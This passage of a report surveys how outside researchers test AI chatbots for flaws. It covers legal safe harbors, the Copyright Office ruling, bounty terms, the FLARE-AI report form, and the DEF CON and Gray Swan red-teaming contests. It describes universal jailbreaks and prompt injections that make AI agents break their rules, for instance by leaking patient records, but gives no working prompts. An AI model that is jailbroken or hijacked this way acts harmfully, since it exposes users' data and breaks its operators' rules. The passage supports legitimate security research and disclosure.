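The group released an open letter with the paper, making the same two requests. It wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications so that companies could not select their own evaluators, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Three members of the group then took the idea to the US government. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accused companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" people who exposed safety flaws.

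A separate effort to change the law was already under way. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201, and it had previously granted one for good-faith security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, and the Hacking Policy Council, which argues for legal protection of security research, wanted the exemption to cover all kinds of harmful outputs. A group of academics including Klyman and Longpre joined them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the office about the value of AI safety research.

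The opponents included a trade association for app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that the exemption would cover disc players with built-in AI. They also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was terms of service, and that the Copyright Office had no power over those.

The office refused the exemption in October 2024, largely for this second reason. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, called the research socially important and probably lawful under copyright law. But she found that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, and that an exemption would not require any company to reopen an account. She cited the safe-harbor paper's statement that "legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions". Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, told IPWatchdog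 (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The Register also doubted that the testers were breaking any digital locks. Someone who opens a new account after a ban logs in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that this is not circumvention. A chatbot processes a jailbreak prompt the same way as any other prompt. An almost endless variety of prompts gets past a chatbot's safeguards in ordinary use, so she concluded that the safeguards don't control access in the sense the law requires.

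She was also unconvinced by the evidence of harm. Southen had finished his project despite the bans, and Midjourney had not threatened him with a claim under Section 1201. *MasterKey* did not report that fear of the law had held back the research. She accepted that petitioners could prove a chilling effect without producing a threatening letter, but they had not named any project dropped because of Section 1201. This was a fair criticism of the petition, but it was less damaging to the wider campaign, which had always treated bans as a separate problem.

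The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed with part of this reasoning. It thought a jailbreak could break the law if it made a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. It also gave more weight to researchers' statements that they were afraid. It supported an exemption, but the Register rejected its view.

The ruling was a smaller defeat for researchers than it seemed, because it gave them a federal office's opinion that ordinary jailbreak testing probably doesn't violate Section 1201. The Register had warned that an exemption might wrongly imply that it does. But her opinion does not bind the courts as a judgment would, and it does not cover other laws or the terms of service. She suggested that Congress might wish to act, but said she would have significant reservations about an exemption for unauthorized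 tests on a company's servers, partly because heavy use of an AI system costs its owner money.

### HackerOne's voluntary promise

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers could adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the safe harbor was needed because that policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

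HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the 2024 legal proposal. An organization that adopts it promises not to sue or report researchers for good-faith work, even if they bypass its technical protections. The organization also exempts them, within limits, from any terms of service that would restrict this work. If someone else sues a researcher, the organization will confirm on request that the research was done in good faith. The definition of good-faith research covers any "unintended outcome" of an AI system, which is broad enough to include a jailbreak. Researchers can lose the protection if, for example, they withhold findings until they are paid or copy a system to build a competitor.

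The statement makes no explicit promise to keep accounts open. Its exemption from the terms of service should help a researcher who appeals a ban, but it does not set up an appeals process or an independent reviewer. HackerOne does advise that an organization should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that the two sides should turn to accepted best practice if they disagree. HackerOne cites the researchers' 2024 policy memo and a 2025 paper on reporting AI flaws among the recommendations that informed the statement.

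Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default for every new program. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test. HackerOne also sells AI testing, so it benefits when more companies invite outside testers, though that is no reason to distrust the safe harbor's text. The safe harbor's value depends on whether the large chatbot developers adopt it. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, but the May 2026 record of Anthropic's policy shows no sign that the company has adopted the AI safe harbor.

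### The European code of practice

The most detailed protection is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company can follow the code to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with outside evaluators in two places.

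The first concerns the tests behind a company's own risk assessment. Companies that sign the code must have both their own staff and qualified independent outsiders carry out these tests. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company may skip the outside evaluation if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could become a loophole, since few organizations have the necessary skills and fewer will be available to a company that starts looking late.

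The rules against retaliation are in a different part of the chapter, on monitoring models after release. Companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, which ordinary customers never see. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and may not train their models on the evaluators' work without permission.

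A company may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. "Technical" retaliation would presumably include closing an account, so the code covers both of the threats that the 2024 paper identified. The evaluators must meet several conditions:

- They must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They must not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and must delete any they come across as soon as the law allows.
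- They must not use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
- They must not use their findings to threaten the company or anybody else.
- They must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. The limit is less than half the usual 90 days. It also lets an evaluator know from the start roughly when the company's say over publication will end, which the American proposals left to negotiation.

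The code's weak point is who counts as an evaluator. It calls evaluators independent, but the company still picks them from those who apply. For this reason, the 2024 paper proposed that universities or other third parties make the selection. Published criteria at least make favoritism easier to spot. Somebody who buys an ordinary subscription and starts testing, as Southen did with Midjourney, is not clearly protected.

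The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, so evaluators of its models can't rely on the code, although the AI Act still applies to Meta.

The Commission, through its AI Office, is responsible for enforcement. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine companies for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

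It is less certain that the Commission could punish retaliation itself. The code is voluntary, and the Act requires companies to test their models but does not mention reprisals against testers. A signatory that banned an evaluator would be breaking its commitment, and the Commission could give less weight to its claim to be following the code. But the code gives the evaluator no right to sue to get the account back.

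### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise now

Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 7, 2026 still contains the wording that the researchers objected to in 2024. It gives the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, though Anthropic says it will generally presume so if the researcher follows the rules. The company promises not to take legal action against people who qualify. However, the policy covers security holes in Anthropic's infrastructure and code and puts jailbreaks out of scope, so the legal promise may not protect a researcher who finds one. An earlier Anthropic policy, which closed to new reports in May 2026, also excluded red-teaming of the company's models.

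In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to disclose anything to anyone until it gives written permission. The policy sets no deadline for that permission. It doesn't restrict what researchers tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' products, which is useful when one attack works on several chatbots. Anthropic has a separate bounty for jailbreaks, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

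OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, though it occasionally runs private campaigns for them that researchers can apply to join. It has a network of outside red-teamers as well. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI vets the members and assigns their work, and that some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. These programs give researchers permission to test and sometimes pay them, but the company decides who gets in.

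Anthropic now hears appeals against its bans and grants a small share of them, whereas the 2024 comparison found no way to challenge one. The company doesn't report how many appeals come from researchers. It invites anyone who finds a jailbreak to email the details to a dedicated address, but the bounty policy that gives the address doesn't promise that the sender's account will stay open.

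## The proposal for standard flaw reports and its trial at DEF CON

Researchers who have been promised that they won't be sued or banned still need to know where to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, March 2025), written by 34 specialists in security, law, policy and machine learning, proposed a reporting system for AI flaws modeled on the one that software companies already use. Several of the specialists had led the safe-harbor campaign. Some had also helped run a trial of formal flaw reporting at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024, where the judges struggled with the large number of weak reports.

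### Why flaws go unreported

In a talk, Longpre (2025) described what people usually do when they find a flaw in an AI system. Some tell nobody because they don't know where or how to report it, some email one company, and others post it on social media so that nobody beats them to it. He told Stanford HAI (*A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, 2025) that neither an email nor a public post ensures a fix. This is too pessimistic about well-connected researchers, since Dropbox got a wider filter from OpenAI within five days, but most people who notice a flaw in a chatbot are not large customers of the company that made it.

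Even experts have had to improvise when reporting flaws in AI systems. In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the testing organization Humane Intelligence held an online workshop on outside evaluation. One speaker was Nicholas Carlini, who had helped expose ChatGPT's memorized training data. According to Princeton CITP's account of the workshop, he began his career testing the security of ordinary software, where standard rules cover whom to tell about a flaw and when. He had no such rules for AI, and would usually write a paper and post it online.

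Longpre also argued that companies need outsiders because their own testers can't cover everything. He estimated that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and a company's test team probably doesn't include fluent speakers of all of them. Doctors, lawyers and journalists will notice mistakes that engineers miss.

The evidence that many flaws go unreported is mostly testimony, because nobody can count reports that people never made. The 24 organizations whose staff helped write the paper include HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting platforms and so have a commercial interest in the proposal. But they also include Google and Microsoft, which would have to deal with the extra reports.

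### The three proposals

Longpre and colleagues want testers to report flaws in a standard format and to follow rules of engagement much like the conditions in the 2024 safe-harbor proposal.

Each company would run a disclosure program that accepts reports of more than security holes. The researchers define a flaw as anything that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm, so biased answers and bad medical advice both qualify. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel complain that many companies offer only an email address. They want a reporting site where testers can stay anonymous while answering the company's questions as it reproduces and fixes the flaw. The program's rules would include a safe harbor.

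The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would take a single report and pass it to everyone affected. Recipients might include model developers, training data suppliers, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later. The center would set the waiting period for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for more time.

A waiting period doesn't suit every flaw, however. If a chatbot flatters its users too much, keeping this quiet for 90 days protects nobody and leaves users uninformed. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, from most problems with a model's behavior. Transluce, an outside evaluator, gives developers advance warning of the security vulnerabilities. A common report format could still serve both categories if the waiting period can vary.

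### What a flaw report contains

A good report lets a company's staff reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. The 2025 template had fields for the system, the time, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policies it violates, and tags to help set priorities. Some of the same researchers then turned it into a working web form, which they describe in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all.

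The table shows the main fields filled in for an invented chatbot called Wren 2. Its maker promises that it replies in the user's language, but it often replies in English to Welsh questions about baking.

| Field | Required | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Yes | "Tester 14" (contact details are optional) |
| System | Yes | Wren 2, version 2.1, standard mode, on the company's website |
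| Date and time | Yes | March 3, 2026, 10:15 to 11:40 a.m., London time |
| Type of flaw | Yes | No harm so far; no obvious use to an attacker |
| Description | Yes | Replies in English when the user asks about baking in Welsh |
| Impact | Yes | Minor inconvenience |
| People affected | No | Welsh speakers, including users of a recipe app built on Wren 2 |
| Steps to reproduce | No | Open a new chat and ask in Welsh how long to bake scones |
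| Frequency | No | 37 of 50 questions about baking; 1 of 50 about gardening |
| Policy violated | No | The product page promises replies in the user's language |
| Session identifiers | No | Codes that let staff find the 100 chats in their logs |
| Evidence | No | Saved transcripts, with a note explaining each file |
| Publication | No | Not yet public; blog post planned for April |

The frequency field matters more for a chatbot than for ordinary software because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and a single English reply might be a fluke. Getting 37 English replies out of 50 shows a pattern, and the company can tell from the comparison with gardening that the problem has something to do with baking.

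Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know exactly which product a tester used. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. Organizations that receive reports said it was also critical to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to. Of the 12 reporting systems the researchers surveyed, only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's included this question.

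The form sorts reports with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. Another question covers child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw, so the form does not accept those reports and directs people to the proper authorities.

### Whom to tell about a shared flaw

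Suppose the tester finds the same Welsh problem in the recipe app and in a rival company's chatbot. The app has the problem because it sends its users' questions to Wren 2, and the rival may have trained its model on similar data. The tester now has three companies to contact and may have missed others, since companies don't always reveal whose model a product uses.

A weakness in a model's programming interface affects its developer and every company that builds on the model. At the 2024 workshop, Carlini said it wasn't clear whom a researcher should tell about such a flaw. The developer is the obvious choice because it can repair the model for everyone, but a repair in one place may not cover every way of accessing the model, as with the 2023 attack on ChatGPT's training data.

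Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a responsible researcher might want to report a flaw to a dozen organizations and could spend a day or more filling in their forms. The surveyed forms had between seven and 53 fields and often asked for similar information in different terms. The researcher also cannot count on the first company to pass the warning along. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A company has little commercial reason to help a rival or to tell it about an embarrassing weakness.

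The tester could publish the Welsh problem for every company to read. A universal jailbreak calls for more care, and a coordinator could limit the risk of leaks by deciding who needs the full details and when. However, the FLARE-AI researchers acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would itself be worth stealing.

### Two days of flaw reports in Las Vegas

The DEF CON trial took place seven months before the 2025 paper appeared. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. Participants earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

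To win, participants had to show that the system's behavior contradicted its documentation. The organizers therefore wrote a new model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately made its claims unachievable, for instance by presenting OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model.

A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report on three criteria:

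- **Significance:** whether the problem was important.
- **Evidence:** whether the data supported the claim.
- **Consistency:** whether the behavior violated the documentation.

The developer therefore helped judge reports about its own model, although volunteers were there to take the participants' side. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. The judges made spot checks and found several reports whose data didn't match the argument.

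### What overwhelmed the judges

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. They had too few people to review all 200 in full, so they began with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage. The most common fault was showing one example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure. This was a natural mistake for people trained in software security, where one working attack is usually enough to prove a vulnerability exists, but a language model will sometimes fail even when it performs as well as its developer claims.

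During the first day, the judges added $50 prizes for interesting single examples while keeping $500 prizes for systematic failures. The smaller prizes encouraged people to continue, but also drew a large number of jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single examples, and again when they withdrew the small prizes for jailbreaks. After talking with them several times, he learned to document systematic failures and won $2,350, almost a third of the total paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies reward small finds but limit how many they will pay for.

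Most reports described ways to get past the safeguards, and the judges often found it hard to say whether an answer was harmful, because that could depend on why the user had asked or on local law and custom. Some reports needed a specialist, such as a lawyer or someone who could tell whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. The judges were able to handle the reports partly because the participants had similar backgrounds and reported similar things. McGregor and colleagues advise companies that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use.

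While reviewing reports, the judges also discovered that a setting participants couldn't see applied WildGuard more leniently than the judges had expected, which made jailbreaks easier. The number of successful jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how OLMo and WildGuard would perform in a stricter setup. McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation should describe the complete system, including its filters, since small changes in how the parts fit together can alter its safety.

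### Repairing the documentation

A researcher with a background in policy showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card's broad claims seemed to support this use. Another Allen Institute document ruled it out, but the participants had not received that document. The organizers responded by adding a disclaimer to the model card.

McGregor and colleagues expect the disclaimer to make responsible users much less likely to repeat a known kind of accident, in which lawyers gave courts citations that a chatbot had made up. That seems optimistic, because the disclaimer helps only people who read it, and the model could still give the same advice. Judging flaws against documentation also lets companies resolve them easily by promising less. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers specify the uses they support as well as rule out those that prove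 unsafe. A company that sells a chatbot as a tool for almost everything would find that difficult.

The organizers had planned the event in three months and put it together using four pieces of software. They wanted better tools next time, including a way for testers to label answers as safe or unsafe, a reputation score to filter out unreliable reporters, and public examples of successful reports. But they doubted that software alone would have been enough, because so many reports improved only after a conversation with the judges. The judges could offer that help to several hundred people in one room, but a company could not offer it to hundreds of millions of users.

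### Who receives shared reports now

FLARE-AI opened to the public on July 1, 2026. Its developers had consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had asked security researchers to try early versions on real flaws they had found. After completing the form, users can download the report or choose who should receive it. The site suggests recipients based on the systems involved and, by default, keeps no copy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged at the launch that the site could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to take them.

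The most important of these for shared flaws is the CERT Coordination Center, which already does this work for ordinary software. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the center's system for coordinating disclosure. The center's specialists review each report and arrange disclosure, if they think it is justified, with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

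This is close to the coordination center that the 2025 paper proposed, but its scope is narrower. According to the FLARE-AI survey, the CERT center's own form covers only vulnerabilities. A report of a universal jailbreak might fit, but a report of biased answers, or of Wren 2's trouble with Welsh, would more naturally go to the developers and a public incident database. The center can tell companies about a flaw, but it can't make them repair it.

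FLARE-AI may also recreate the judges' problem at DEF CON on a larger scale. In WIRED's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the 2025 paper, welcomed the site but warned that such schemes can attract a flood of minor reports and need the backing of credible, authoritative organizations. The form's detailed questions should help recipients sort reports, but making reports easier to send will probably bring in more weak ones. FLARE-AI's developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

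The US government could supply some of that authority. A bill introduced in June 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting program and a national database of AI flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, and the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw almost exactly as the researchers do. The announcement from Representative Deborah Ross's office, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, presents the program as a way for developers to disclose weaknesses in their own models. Under the committee's broader text, the institute would also recommend ways for universities and nonprofits to share information. The bill, which the committee approved unanimously, contains no safe harbor for people who submit reports and would not require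 companies to fix the flaws in the database.

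## Bug bounties and public red-teaming contests

FLARE-AI lets people report jailbreaks but doesn't pay them for finding them. A bug bounty pays testers and gives them permission to look. Public contests are similar, except that an outside organizer usually runs them and the testers compete with one another. Both attract skilled people who would never write a research paper. But the funder usually decides what testers look for, and often what they may say about it afterwards.

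### How a jailbreak bounty works

Bounties for ordinary software pay for many kinds of security hole in a listed product, while jailbreak bounties usually set a specific task, as in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Researchers had three weeks to apply, and OpenAI chose whom to admit. Those admitted had to find one prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from an empty chat and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial success.

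Companies require a universal jailbreak to get every question answered because someone trying to make a weapon would need many answers. The rule also gives a clear result, but it can hide near misses. A prompt that gets nine answers out of ten doesn't qualify, though it would still worry most people.

Some bounties are open to anyone, but most of those for jailbreaks require an application or an invitation. One practical reason, given in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), is that a smaller group gets faster feedback. Selection also keeps dangerous material among people the company has checked. But, as with the researcher access programs of 2024, it means a company can quietly turn away its critics.

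### Anthropic's filter tests of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for its released models when it announced a new round in 2024. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered participants early access to a safeguard and up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as chemical or biological weapons. The safeguard was a set of classifiers that Anthropic had trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude should and shouldn't help with.

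Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-month test in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten, and the top reward went unclaimed. Paying the participants $50 an hour would have cost Anthropic at least $150,000.

This prototype blocked too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic revised it. The new version increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing power than Claude without filters. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The tests were automated and used artificial prompts, which challenge the filters less than a determined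 person would.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a demonstration system with eight levels. It took participants five days to pass them all. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, and that four teams earned $55,000 in total. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another did so with a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

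The open crowd's success within a week is not directly comparable to the invited testers' failure over two months, because the two groups attacked different filters. The crowd faced a revised version that blocked fewer harmless requests, which may also have made it easier to get past. The task was different too, with eight levels to pass instead of ten questions to answer.

In May 2025, Anthropic went back to using invited testers and raised the top reward to $25,000. The testers tried to break unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until May 18. On May 22, Anthropic moved them to a new program for Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks from people outside the program. The company has since developed a second generation of the filters.

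### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for now

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced its occasional biology bounties with a permanent private program for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those admitted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The task has varied between rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, required answers to five questions instead of ten and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool.

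Under terms from May 2026, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It opened a further program on HackerOne in July. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a jailbreak must reveal detailed information about biological threats, whereas the 2024 round also covered chemical and other weapons. Participants receive the test questions and free access to a model with the same filters as the company's most advanced product, so they don't have to pay for thousands of prompts. Anthropic scores the answers against an internal scale and has sole discretion over the award.

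Even a $50,000 reward may not be generous, because FAR.AI estimates that the search would cost a tester more than $14,000, and a tester who fails may get nothing.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that covers other kinds of failure. For example, it pays for attacks that take control of somebody else's AI agent (a chatbot that can use tools and act on its own) at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a "discrete" remedy, but the need for such a remedy rules out many flaws in a model's behavior.

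Google's October 2025 bug bounty rules exclude jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model doesn't behave as its developer intended). Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google wants people to submit these problems through its products' feedback function. Google told SecurityWeek that a reward program was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, so the exclusion doesn't reflect a general reluctance to pay outsiders.

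An earlier version of the rules (Google, 2023) excluded harmful answers already available online. This is sensible for technical information, because a chatbot that repeats a public web page adds little danger. It makes less sense when a chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt themselves, because that harm doesn't depend on the information being hard to find.

The two companies that buy jailbreaks now concentrate on biology, with good reason, because a biological weapon could kill far more people than most other kinds of misuse. But biology was already among the best-defended areas in the AI Security Institute's tests, and someone who finds a universal jailbreak for fraud or harassment cannot sell it to either program.

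### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

Contests can test more broadly. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held one with the AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 simulated situations. In one of them, an assistant at a medical office was supposed to keep one patient's records from other patients. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every situation.

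The attack success rate ranged from 1.47 percent for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3, according to Gray Swan (2025). Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so a company's reputation could not influence their choice of target. But they could spend more time on some models than on others, and two models were added late, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Even the lowest rate is a concern for an agent with access to real records or money, since an attacker can keep trying.

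Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 winners, roughly 8 percent of the participants. The top ten won about $54,000 of that, and Gray Swan and the institute offered them fast-tracked job interviews. The contest also offered prizes for spotting false refusals, which the OpenAI and Anthropic jailbreak bounties don't reward. Software made the first decision on each entry and the institute's staff reviewed appeals, so the companies did not judge their own products.

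The developers still had some influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and the sponsoring labs received the full set of attacks. Gray Swan also withheld the names of seven of the 22 models because their developers asked it to. It sells security services to businesses and works with AI developers to protect their models, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose products it ranks. Its *Agent Red Teaming* page did promise participants that the company would not train its own defenses on their attacks.

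Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter were on the Carnegie Mellon team that published working jailbreak code in 2023. They are also among the Gray Swan researchers who reported on a follow-up contest, and this time they released much less. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The paper names the models and gives the success rate of attacks on each, from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, while the British and American governments received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on an open model, all of which had failed against the closed models.

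This arrangement lets customers compare products without giving attackers much to copy. But the rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed in real life, because participants could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which were among the companies tested, wrote the paper with the testers. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

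### Whose concerns the tests serve

Participants in bounties and contests start from a list of failures that someone else has chosen. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) examined who chooses the failures and who benefits. They interviewed 26 people who had organized or taken part in red-teaming, and observed three public events in the United States, including a 2023 contest at DEF CON, a year before the flaw-reporting trial there. One of the two organizations behind the study had helped to host that contest.

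Researchers have found that red-teaming usually serves the organization that owns the system, by making its product more secure. Public events let other people ask about what mattered to them. At an event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, a participant asked a chatbot about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and it couldn't answer. A student at DEF CON asked about her small hometown in India and got only generalities. Both findings point to communities whose history is missing from the data, but a jailbreak bounty wouldn't pay for either one.

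The public's influence was limited, however, because the companies had already built the systems and participants could only point out failures. Their prompts also gave developers useful data. One community college student valued the chance to make AI development fairer but worried that, behind the friendly image, companies were "just harvesting data". Singh and colleagues concluded that such events might be better for teaching people about the limits of AI than for finding new kinds of failure. That teaching is worthwhile, but a company shouldn't present it as proof that experts have tested its product.

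Paid testers had a different complaint, that companies rarely told them what had changed because of their work. One had heard that his prompts might help update the filters and the content policy, but never learned whether they did. A tester in this position can't check a fix or warn the company that it missed something.

Non-disclosure agreements led some contracted testers to withhold safety problems from the companies paying them to find those problems. Reporting a problem would have brought it under the agreement and prevented the testers from speaking about it in public later. Singh and colleagues heard this from a small group, mostly in 2023, before today's bounties existed, so it is unclear how often testers withhold problems now.

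### The case for secrecy, and its costs

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this work confidential. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could help an attacker as soon as it became public. Even a patched one can be dangerous if the fix missed close variants. If the test questions leaked, a company could no longer trust the results, and attackers might learn from the questions what to look for. Singh and colleagues say most people in the field accept that developers need confidentiality before they will share unfinished models. They also warn that companies forced to publish every result might run fewer or easier tests.

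These reasons justify hiding the attack and the questions, but Anthropic's terms go much further. Without the company's permission, participants may reveal only that the program exists and that they took part. They may not discuss a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, and the published terms set no end date for this restriction. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. It has used this freedom fairly, for instance by acknowledging the universal jailbreak of February 2025. But if it ever left a serious jailbreak unfixed, the person who found it could not disclose that without the company's permission.

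Unlike Anthropic's policy on ordinary security holes, the terms also seem to stop a participant from warning OpenAI or Google that the same jailbreak works on their products. A narrower agreement could keep the attack secret but let the participant alert other developers. After a fixed period, the participant could also publish when they reported the flaw, how severe it was and whether the company had fixed it.

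For many testers, a bounty is still a better deal than working alone. Someone without a university's support gets a legitimate way to attack a leading model, a person to report to and perhaps a large payment. But the contract means they are not independent researchers while they take part, although Anthropic called its 2024 participants "independent jailbreakers".

One of the people Singh and colleagues interviewed suggested that governments and charitable foundations should pay red-teamers instead, to remove the conflict of interest. The 2025 agent contest partly did this. A government institute was its main sponsor and judged appeals, but developers still contributed to the prizes, and seven of the models they submitted remained anonymous.

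## University tests of 2025 and 2026, and how companies answered

Researchers who don't depend on a bounty can test for whatever they think is important, and three university studies used that freedom differently. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School (2026), tested whether ordinary persuasion weakens a chatbot's safeguards. *For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!*, by Schoene and Canca at Northeastern University in Boston (2025), tested how chatbots treat users who say they want to hurt themselves. *Dark LLMs*, by Fire, Elbazis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel (2025), reported a universal jailbreak and criticized the companies' replies.

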